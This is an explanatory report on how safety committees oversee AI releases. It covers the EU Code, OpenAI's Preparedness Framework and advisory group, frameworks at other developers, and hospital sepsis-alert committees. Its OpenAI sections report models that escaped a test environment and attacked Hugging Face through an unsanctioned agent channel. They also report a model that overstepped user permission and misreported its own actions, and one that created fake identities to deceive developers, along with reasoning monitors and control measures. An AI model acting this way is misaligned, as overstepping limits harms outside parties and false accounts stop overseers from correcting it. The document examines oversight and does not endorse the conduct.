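The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives developers of the most advanced models a more demanding template. It is part of a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. When the Commission released it in July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement yet of how the EU expected these companies to test and secure their models.

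The Code concerns systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. For each risk, a company normally has to define measurable levels based on what a model can do, including at least one level that its model has not reached. It must explain how it uses these levels to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin because tests may underestimate a model and people may bypass its safeguards. The company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable.

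The company then has to justify that finding in detail in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The report must also describe how the company made the decision, whether outsiders influenced it, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This last requirement is the most worth copying, since a company that has named those conditions in advance will find it harder to explain them away if they arise.

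The Code divides responsibility among four roles. A board committee or an independent body oversees the process. The executives who run research and products manage the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not also run research or products. An internal auditor or someone similar tells the board whether the arrangement is adequate. A company may organise itself differently, but this arrangement is enough to comply. In the filter example, Harker would manage the risk and the chief risk officer's staff would check the triggers.

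A company must update its report when it has reason to believe something has materially undermined its justification. Examples include new capabilities, access to new tools, and a serious incident or near miss, even one involving a similar model from another company. If the company changes a model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the new assessment before it releases the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

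These duties are stricter than most committees' rules, but they have gaps. The company itself decides whether its justification has been "materially undermined", and the Code does not require a numerical trigger. The report does not have to include rejected options or dissent. The AI Office can let a company deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim one, so a model could be on sale for three weeks before the regulator sees all the evidence.

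### How much to publish

Publishing a full record would help attackers and competitors, so under the Code a company gives the AI Office everything except what national security law forbids it to share. The company has to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

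California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish their safety framework and, within 30 days of any material change, to publish the new version and justify the change, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that developers may redact the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. An analysis by the California State Assembly notes that legislators removed a requirement to publish risk assessments of models that companies use internally. A state office receives confidential summaries instead.

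The company could safely publish the filter options, the number of harmless requests each would block, the vote and the reasons. It should withhold the filter's detailed rules, the test requests and any trick that still works. Whether to publish the catch rate is less clear. An attacker gains little from knowing that B stops 80% of dangerous requests overall, but a separate rate for each topic would show where to try first. Anthropic has published refusal rates and attack results for its own filters, so a company that calls all such figures trade secrets should have to explain why.

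Someone other than the product's owner should approve each redaction and record the reason. The committee's external member should see the unredacted version, so that someone outside the company can judge whether the summary is fair.

### One trial, twelve committees

Even good records don't show whether a committee decided well. The best-studied comparable committees are those that approve medical research on people, called research ethics committees in Britain and institutional review boards in the United States. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* mentions a 2011 review that found 43 studies of boards at American universities alone.

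For *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) sent the same proposal for a real trial on premature babies to 12 British committees, whose members did not know that other committees had received it. Some hospitals stop milk feeds during a blood transfusion and others continue them, and nobody knows which is better at preventing a gut disease that kills about a third of the babies who get it. The trial would randomly assign babies to one practice or the other. Parents would receive an explanation, and their baby would take part unless they opted out.

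Nine committees approved the trial, and the other three rejected it because of the opt-out. One of the three called it "recruitment without consent". A fourth committee also thought the opt-out unethical at first, but approved the trial after the researchers sent more evidence. A fifth approved it on condition that parents received a card explaining how to withdraw. If you picked two of the 12 committees at random, there would be a 41% chance that they had reached opposite decisions.

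The researchers gave every committee the same standard answers and refused to drop the opt-out, so the differences did not come from the applicants. The committees agreed about the facts of the trial but disagreed about a value. However, only 27 of the 88 committees invited were willing to take part, and those may not be typical. The researchers also wanted their methods approved and describe the three rejections as a cause for concern, but someone who thinks parents should always give explicit consent would be more concerned about the nine approvals.

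Trace and Kolstoe analysed the minutes from this trial and from two exercises run by the Health Research Authority, which oversees England's committees, looking at the reasons as well as the decisions. In one exercise, 15 committees reviewed a study of Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections. Nine gave a provisional opinion, which asks for changes, and six gave an unfavourable one. In the other, 20 committees reviewed a study of sleeping boxes for babies who share a bed with their parents, and split 15 to 5.

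To measure consistency, Trace and Kolstoe calculated the share of each committee's issues that more than half of the committees had raised. The average was 0.23 for the herbal medicine, 0.35 for the sleeping boxes and 0.32 for the trial on premature babies. Only one of the 47 reviews scored above 0.5. Committees in the two official exercises knew they were being tested and couldn't question the researchers, so their decisions are less reliable evidence than those in the blind trial. The scoring method also means that a committee would score lower for noticing a serious danger that all the others had missed.

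### Five measures of whether a committee matters

An organisation can track five things about its committee, but each can give a false impression.

The share of proposals that the committee changes is the easiest measure to calculate. A share of zero is worrying. The National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* describes a 1969 survey of 300 American review boards, 34% of which had never changed or rejected a project. A high share doesn't prove that the committee improves proposals. In a later study of 61 institutions, boards changed or requested more information about half of all projects. They often rewrote consent forms, but the new forms were no easier to read.

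The changes a committee requests can do harm. *Variability in Local IRB Regulation* (Robertson, 2012) describes a study that needed approval at 43 US veterans' hospitals. Twelve hospitals asked for changes that directly increased the risk to participants, and staff spent 4,680 hours on the approvals. A committee may also request few changes for a good reason, if engineers have learned what it will ask and fix the problems first. An auditor could pick ten changes each year and check whether each one reduced a risk or a burden.

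Another measure is how often management overrules the committee. If this never happens, either management respects the members or the members recommend only what management already wants. A count also treats all decisions as equal. Axon accepted its board's advice on facial recognition and rejected it on Taser drones, which would count as following the advice 50% of the time. Reading the overruled cases is more informative than counting them. OMB lets outsiders do this by requiring agencies to publish a summary of every waiver from its minimum safeguards, with the justification.

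Reported decision times depend on which periods are counted. The 12 British committees took a median of 14 working days, excluding the time researchers spent writing their replies. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, found that 14 American boards approved a study in 14 days on average, after local teams had taken 45 days to submit it. Among the genetics projects in *Ethical Considerations Related to Return of Results from Genomic Medicine Projects*, the quickest approval followed several years of meetings that included the board's leaders. An AI committee should count from the day a team starts preparing its proposal to the day the team may act, though a short time may still reflect a careless review.

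Comparing the committee's forecasts with what happened is a better test of its judgement, except for rare disasters. Suppose the committee gives each of 20 releases a 1% chance of a serious incident when the true chance is 5%. There is still a 36% chance that none of the releases will have one, and the committee will then look well calibrated. It should therefore also forecast common events, such as the number of appeals in the first month. A forecast should not count as a mistake if the warning prevented the event, as when members predict an attack and the engineers block it in time.

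The remaining measure is whether similar cases get similar answers. A large organisation can test this by sending the same proposal to two of its committees, as Gale and colleagues did. A small one can resubmit an old case with the names changed, although members may recognise it. Gale and colleagues also want a searchable collection of past decisions, which a committee with good records would already have.

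But consistent answers can all be wrong. In 1982 Goldman and Katz gave 22 American boards three proposals that contained serious ethical problems, flawed scientific designs and incomplete consent forms. According to the National Academies' summary, a substantial number of boards approved the flawed designs. One board's chair replied that judging scientific design wasn't part of the job. An AI committee can run the same test by planting an error in a practice case, such as a false positive rate that leaves out medical users. Its charter must first say clearly that members should look for such errors.

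### Common failures and their signs

| Failure | Sign in the records | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Late review | The company announced a launch date before the committee first saw the system | The committee had already approved the design |
| Rubber-stamping | Approvals with no questions, conditions or changes | Staff settled the problems before the meeting |
| Endless delay | A case returns for a third time, with questions that members could have asked at the first meeting | New test results raised new questions |
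| Missing data | The same field says "unknown" in one record after another, and the committee approves anyway | Nobody can measure it, and the record gives a range instead |
| Silenced dissent | Members' private judgements differ before the meeting, but the record shows no dissent | The discussion changed people's minds, and the record says what changed them |

No single sign is enough to show that a committee is rubber-stamping. One American hospital board in the National Academies' collection was unanimous in 97% of its cases and rejected nothing in a year, but it attached comments to 64% of new proposals and deferred another 8%. *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* reports that some Japanese boards' review comments say only "no issues". Such comments are more suspicious, although the reviewers may have thought carefully without writing much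 down.

Silenced dissent is the hardest problem to detect because it leaves the least evidence. The EU Code suggests anonymous surveys that ask whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns. Lay members need particular attention. The 28 non-scientists on the boards of the US National Institutes of Health said their colleagues listened to them, but lay and outside members at academic medical centres reported feeling ill prepared and not respected. If seven specialists on a committee of nine rate its openness at 5 out of 5 and two patients rate it at 1, the average of 4.1 hides the patients' dissatisfaction. Reporting the patients' scores separately would reveal who gave them, so someone from outside the organisation should interview the patients instead.

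## Release committees at AI developers

An AI developer needs its safety committee most when it is about to release a new model. OpenAI has described its release procedure in some detail, and events in 2026 tested the procedure several times.

### How a case reaches OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI announced the Safety Advisory Group in December 2023, soon after its board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse CEO decisions* that executives would decide whether to release a model and the board could reverse their decisions. OpenAI's current rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), cover only severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

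Under the framework, OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice produce a known biological weapon, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" threshold creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it.

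The group consists of OpenAI leaders from different departments. Staff first send it a Capabilities Report with the results of automated tests. The group can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study. Staff also prepare a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, how well that protection works, the residual risk and the weaknesses of the evidence. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release.

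OpenAI asks the group to make its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This spares engineers needless work, but it also means the advisers weigh disruption before the executives do. The executives may therefore never learn what the advisers would have requested on safety grounds alone.

### Who decides and who can reverse it

| Body | Who sits on it | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
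| Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI leaders whom the chief executive or a delegate appoints for one year | Recommends |
| "OpenAI Leadership" | The chief executive or a delegate | Decides, and accepts the residual risk |
| Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company | Can demand reports, require safeguards and halt a release |

The chief executive can decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", in the framework's words. This rule is reasonable because a committee that can delay a launch indefinitely can block it without ever having to justify doing so. But the rule also lets an executive go ahead while the advisers are still waiting for a test result.

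One-year terms bring new people into OpenAI's advisory group, and the chief executive can reappoint members to keep experience in it. But the terms also weaken the group's independence, because a member who opposes a launch late in a term may soon need the chief executive's approval to stay. The chair, whom the chief executive also appoints, makes any final decision the group needs, so the chief executive could receive the same recommendation whether members were unanimous or narrowly split. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, but does not mention dissent. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material, so they have some chance of noticing when executives ignore the advice.

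Outsiders have no guaranteed role in this procedure. The group "may opt" to seek independent expert opinions, and OpenAI commissions outside tests if it thinks a release warrants them and suitable testers are available. OpenAI's well-being council consists of outsiders, but it advises on different questions.

A company could copy this procedure and fix its main weaknesses with two small changes. The board committee could appoint the chair, and the company could require the chief executive to notify the board committee in writing whenever he or she rejects a recommendation. The framework gives the board committee "visibility into processes" and lets it ask for reports, but does not require such a notice, so directors may not learn of a decision they would want to reverse.

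### The board's safety committee

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to conduct a 90-day review of the company's practices. That September it became a permanent oversight committee with the power to delay releases, according to SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices*. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired it since then.

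The legal position of OpenAI's safety committee became stronger in October 2025, when the company restructured. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change on conditions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by advocacy groups that had criticised the restructuring, examines each condition. The committee belongs to the foundation's board and can require safeguards, including a halt to a release. When the company's directors decide about safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

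Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for information had held up a model on many other occasions. He said there had been no pushback. So the directors, unlike the Safety Advisory Group, can delay a release by asking questions. His testimony is good evidence that they use their power, but outsiders don't know which models they delayed or why.

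Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can keep up with the company. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the advocacy groups found no public evidence that the committee had dedicated staff. Almost all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the same people had to oversee the company and help run it. In September 2026 Kolter was the only exception, and the agreements required a second by late October.

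The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. He attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, so he appears to be the second director the agreements required. Christiano also advises the US government's centre for AI standards, where he will recuse himself from all model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI, so the government loses his help in testing models. He can read a Safeguards Report critically for the committee, but he has another job, and the committee still needs staff.

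### A second framework for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with California's law on advanced AI and the EU's Code of Practice. It covers smaller disasters than the first, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and adds the risks of harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. As the EU Code requires, OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could make that justification fail. Its advisory group and outside experts contribute "as available and appropriate".

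The newer document refers readers back to the *Preparedness Framework* on who decides, so the chief executive's authority and the ban on filibustering still apply.

Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a watered-down version of the older one. OpenAI risks penalties in California if it breaks the newer framework, but some of its firmest promises are only in the older one. These include halting development of a model that reaches a Critical threshold and making the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI says the frameworks differ because the older one also covers practices that go beyond what the law requires. That is a fair reason to have two documents, but anyone relying on one of OpenAI's promises needs to know which document contains it.

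The older framework was also out of date. According to Not For Private Gain, by September 2026 OpenAI had not revised it since April 2025, despite promising to review it at least once a year. The framework still described the company's structure as it was before the restructuring. OpenAI had announced in August that it would update the framework.

### When the danger comes before the release

A release committee acts too late if a model does damage while the company is still testing it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 AI agents had exchanged messages through a channel they were not supposed to have, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. On 27 June OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required".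 The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on those tests. Not For Private Gain points out that nobody has said publicly whether the board's safety committee knew about the earlier warning signs.

On 7 August OpenAI determined that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have Critical cyber capabilities. The *Preparedness Framework* required the company to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face attack and the Astra finding as the reasons for new precautions. The company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security caused significant costs and delays.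 The new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers.

One of OpenAI's new rules would be useful to other organisations. When the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, and they don't need to call a meeting first.

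OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Not For Private Gain objects that the company had still not added safeguards for Critical models to its framework and was improvising them. By then, OpenAI had listed measures such as isolated test environments and tighter network restrictions. It is debatable whether such a list counts as the standard the framework calls for, and the framework names nobody outside OpenAI to decide.

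#### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Safety Advisory Group can only judge the evidence it receives. In 2023 a Preparedness team tested models for catastrophic risks and was to send the group a monthly report. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded this team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. According to TNW, nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now share the work. The team's former head, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed at OpenAI to study the implications of self-improving AI.

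Specialists who sit with the engineers can spot problems earlier, whereas product teams may ignore warnings from a central office. But if a biology specialist and a cybersecurity specialist each examine one part of a model, someone still has to consider the whole. The specialists may also find it harder to object to a launch that their own team is working towards. An organisation that chooses this arrangement should name one person to combine the findings for the committee, who doesn't answer to anyone responsible for the launch date.

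### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, citing the original report in The Wall Street Journal, says the model was less likely than earlier models to give up before finishing a task, a fault OpenAI calls laziness. But it was more likely to carry on without the user's permission, sometimes turned to outside tools or services when that could be unsafe, and gave less reliable accounts of what it had done.

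These two faults make each other worse. Users can correct a model that exceeds its instructions if it accurately reports what it did, but if the report is wrong, they may not find out that it exceeded them until something breaks.

Jain told CBS News (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*) that "there's a trade off" between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness". For example, an agent that needs a file it can't open could ask for access or look for another way in. Training it to overcome obstacles may encourage it to look for another way in, along with more useful kinds of persistence.

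In an invented example, the old model finishes 700 of 1,000 difficult tasks and exceeds its authorisation in 5 of them, while the new one finishes 760 and exceeds it in 15. The new model therefore finishes six more tasks for each additional time it oversteps. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the model does when it oversteps, since reading an extra document is much less serious than using somebody else's password. On a service that handles a million such tasks a day, the new model would overstep 10,000 more times a day.

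Jain also said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests a fixed limit. If the limit in the invented example were 10 oversteps per 1,000 tasks, the new model would fail no matter how many tasks it finished. The news accounts don't give GPT-6.1 Astra's test scores or the level it had to reach.

OpenAI kept some of its work on the model. It planned to find out what had caused the decline and to use the same underlying model for later versions of GPT-6.

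#### What is public about the decision

The public knows roughly what was wrong with the model, when OpenAI had hoped to launch it, and what the company's head of safety systems thought. The accounts attribute the decision to OpenAI but do not identify who made it. It is also unclear from them whether the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation or whether the board's safety committee reviewed the decision.

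Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the decision would fall to Altman or his delegate. It is less clear whether the Safety Advisory Group had to be involved. The group's job is to assess risks of severe harm, and a model that sends an unauthorised email doesn't normally cause any. But the framework suggests reliable instruction-following as one safeguard for a model with dangerous abilities. In a model that is good at hacking, a tendency to ignore its limits could be a severe risk.

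OpenAI's promise to publish its reasoning may not help, because it applies to major deployments and OpenAI never deployed this model. A short notice would fill the gap. It could state the group's recommendation, who made the decision, which limit the model missed and what would have to change before a release. The notice would show outsiders whether the committee had stopped the launch or had only been told of the decision, and it would be of little use to an attacker.

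### Reviews before a model leaves the laboratory

OpenAI has since extended its reviews to earlier stages. On the day it cancelled the launch, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that a company should have structured safety documents before it continues any large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A full safety case would be an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make one that rigorous and treats it as a long-term goal.

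OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a safety review to move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet know how the model will behave. Once more people can use the model, its own behaviour and the controls around it matter more. The company says these requirements slow its releases and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it held back.

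This is better than a single review before launch. Such a review would have come too late for the Hugging Face attack, which happened before anyone outside the company could use the models involved.

The *Preparedness Framework* makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for reviewing every release within its scope, but OpenAI writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board committee. The looser wording may reflect the larger number of reviews, since a group of senior leaders can't examine every experiment. It could also let the company bypass the group in an important case. OpenAI could remove the doubt by listing the decisions that must go to the group, such as any release of a model at a High threshold and any resumption of training after a serious incident.

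### Whether a company should decide alone

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, thinks OpenAI was probably right to cancel the model but should not have been the one to decide. Having the best model attracts customers and investors, and some users responded to the cancellation by promising to switch to Anthropic. A rival that is further behind has even more reason to take risks. Jackson also argues that OpenAI's record doesn't justify blind trust. It had repeatedly failed to contain its own models, and it apparently took weeks to tell officials after its agents accessed Australian government medical data. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

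OpenAI accepted a costly delay even though no regulator forced it to. It gave up an October launch and announced the decision the day before DevDay, its event for software developers. Some people suspected the announcement was a publicity stunt to make the model sound powerful. Jackson finds this unconvincing, partly because investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, said AI companies should manage any safety risks themselves, CBS News reported. OpenAI's position is closer to Jackson's. In a policy statement, it called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do, and supported four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments.

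The delay is evidence that safety concerns can prevail over a launch date at OpenAI. But it is only one case, and outsiders are more likely to hear about a cancelled launch than about a warning that executives overruled. OpenAI had released the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. According to Jackson, Britain's AI Security Institute reported on the day of the cancellation that GPT-6 Astra had made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. For instance, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, which makes it harder to predict what it would do in real use.

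In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the company of putting growth before safety and said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. The company's restraint in September does not address these allegations, because they concern how it handled models during development.

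Jackson's argument is strongest for dangers to people who never chose to use the product. A customer who dislikes a lazy model can go elsewhere, but Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's tests. A regulator would need to see the same reports as the Safety Advisory Group and have staff who could question them, or it would approve whatever the company recommended. It could set limits for the most serious risks and keep the power to stop a release without having to decide every launch. The company would then balance laziness against persistence within those limits.

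### Other developers' arrangements

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, many based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The table compares four companies' arrangements as their frameworks described them in late 2025. The score covers risk governance, which includes who decides, who can challenge the decision and who audits it.

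| Company | Main person or body | Oversight and outside checks | Governance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving relevant training and release decisions | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the reports; outsiders review compliance about once a year | 49% |
| G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi | A Frontier AI Governance Board of four senior officers | Company leaders see test results at least every six months; outsiders audit compliance every year | 38% |
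| OpenAI | The chief executive, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | A board committee can reverse decisions; outsiders check security | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" that review changes to the framework | Outside advice is optional | 12% |

The median governance score was 20%. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have scored 75%, so most could improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use.

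Anthropic scored highest although it had no standing advisory committee. It had a named officer responsible for the policy, and another body, the Trust, received its safety reports and release decisions before a model came out. Staff could report violations anonymously to the officer, and Anthropic promised a way to take complaints about the officer to the directors. A named officer is easier to hold responsible than a committee, but one person can miss things that a doctor or a security specialist would notice. Stelling and colleagues also could not tell whether the officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge them.

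G42 was the only company with a full risk committee at management level. Its members were the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. They could probably judge whether a release followed the policy. None of the four titles suggests expertise in biology or experience as a user of the system, so the committee would have to get that knowledge elsewhere.

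OpenAI scored 90% for its advisory committee, 90% for board oversight and zero for internal audit. It scored only 50% for its ability to challenge management, partly because executives can decide without the advisory group.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written promises, which required judgement, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Google DeepMind's low score therefore does not show that it releases models carelessly. But an outsider could not have learned from the framework who could stop a Google DeepMind release.

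Some promises also depend on what competitors do. OpenAI and Anthropic allowed themselves to reduce their safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve less when people can get the same help from another. Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses could lead companies to lower their standards together. A committee that uses one should at least record its original standard, so that nobody mistakes the weaker standard for the one it once thought safe.

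### What outsiders can verify

Anyone can check whether a framework names a decision-maker, but it is much harder to find out whether the company followed the framework. The compliance reviews that Anthropic and G42 promised help somewhat, but an auditor can confirm that the right people received a report without checking whether the report was correct. In 2025 none of the twelve companies committed to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

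In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements for four organisations to work as "embedded assessors". Apollo Research is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, is assessing alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire is analysing models' internal workings during training.

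*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, describes Apollo's terms for working inside OpenAI. A team of six will spend four months there and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

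In September Altman had promised assessors "employee-like access". Researchers told Boise State Public Radio that the programme falls well short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

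Restrictions on talking to members make a release committee harder for outsiders to judge. Test results can show that a model was dangerous, but a member who unsuccessfully opposed the launch may be the only person who can explain why the company released it anyway. An organisation that wants outsiders to assess its committee should let them interview members privately and compare the committee's recommendations with the executives' decisions.

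Outside evaluators have helped the public understand the risks at AI companies. Boise State Public Radio mentions a recent report about Anthropic's use of AI to significantly speed up model development, which raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful models on its own. A release committee also needs to know how fast models are improving so it can schedule its next review in time.

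## AI committees in hospitals and public agencies

Committees in hospitals and public agencies usually can't send a model back to the engineers who built it, as a release committee at an AI developer can, because their organisations buy much of their AI from others. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that contractors had helped to develop 72% of the US federal AI systems in full operation in 2025, counting only systems whose origin the agencies disclosed.

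The buyer's committee therefore has fewer mitigations to choose from. It can set the score that triggers an alert, require a person to check the output, limit the system to certain wards or cases, monitor the results, and withdraw the system if they are poor.

### A tool's path through a hospital committee

Duke University's health system in North Carolina runs a frequently cited programme called ABCDS Oversight (for algorithm-based clinical decision support), with checkpoints where the hospital can stop a model. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* reports that the programme covered 52 models when Duke's staff published a description of it. That number indicates the workload, but not how often the programme changed or refused a model.

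Suppose an emergency department wants software that warns of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The department should name on the intake form who will be responsible for the alert and which decision it will change, such as whether a nurse calls a doctor. The committee then assigns a risk tier. A sepsis alert needs a full review because a patient it misses may die and a false alarm may lead to unnecessary antibiotics, whereas software that drafts staff rotas might need only a short check.

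Analysts next test the model on data from the hospital's own past patients. At this stage, Duke requires clinical performance measures as well as the usual technical validation. The next phase, which Duke calls silent evaluation, is the second of four that *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes. During silent evaluation, the model scores current patients but staff don't see the scores, so nobody's treatment changes.

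A hospital has to test a prediction model silently, with its alerts hidden from staff, before it switches the alerts on. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied a model that four American health systems were already using. They identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders for cultures and antibiotics. Alerts might have prompted some of those orders, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. The researchers would have preferred to test the old and new versions silently side by side, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. The rate of sepsis diagnoses hadn't changed after the new model arrived, which makes a large distortion less likely.

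If the results are good enough, the committee can approve the alert with conditions. It might allow the alert only in the emergency department, at a stated threshold, with a named nurse on each shift to respond and a review after six months. Monitoring then has to cover the staff as well as the software, since even an accurate alert doesn't help if nobody responds to it.

The 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, emphasises risk-based management, governance teams from several disciplines, openness with patients and continuous monitoring. A code of conduct from the National Academy of Medicine is more specific about members, calling for clinicians, data scientists, ethicists and patient representatives, according to *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence*. A hospital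 could fill the clinicians' places with doctors alone, but nurses at the University of Michigan showed that this would be a mistake when the committee is considering a sepsis alert.

### Choosing a sepsis threshold

Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes, and each hospital chose the score that would set off an alert.

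In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. With alerts set at a score of 6 or higher, it flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 in which sepsis occurred.

Over the study's 319 days, that averages about 22 flagged patients a day, fewer than three of whom had sepsis. Another five a day had sepsis but triggered no alert. Lowering the alert threshold is the obvious way to catch more of them. The first column below uses the Michigan figures. The second shows invented but plausible results for a threshold low enough to catch 60% of sepsis patients.

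| Per day | Score of 6 | Lower threshold (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis patients flagged | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| Sepsis patients missed | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| False alarms | 19 | 47 |
| All alarms | 22 | 52 |

The lower threshold produces about 13 more false alarms for each extra sepsis patient it detects. If staff investigated every alarm, most committees would probably accept this trade-off, since an unnecessary check takes minutes and untreated sepsis can kill.

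But staff who hear 52 alarms a day at the lower threshold, 47 of them false, learn to ignore alarms. If nurses act on 80% of alarms at the higher threshold, they reach about 2.1 sepsis patients a day. At the lower threshold, they would have to act on at least 44% of alarms to reach as many. If they acted on only 35%, they would reach 1.7, so the lower threshold would help fewer patients. A hospital can measure this response rate from its own records, so the committee could approve the lower threshold on condition that the hospital raises it again if staff act on fewer than half of the alarms.

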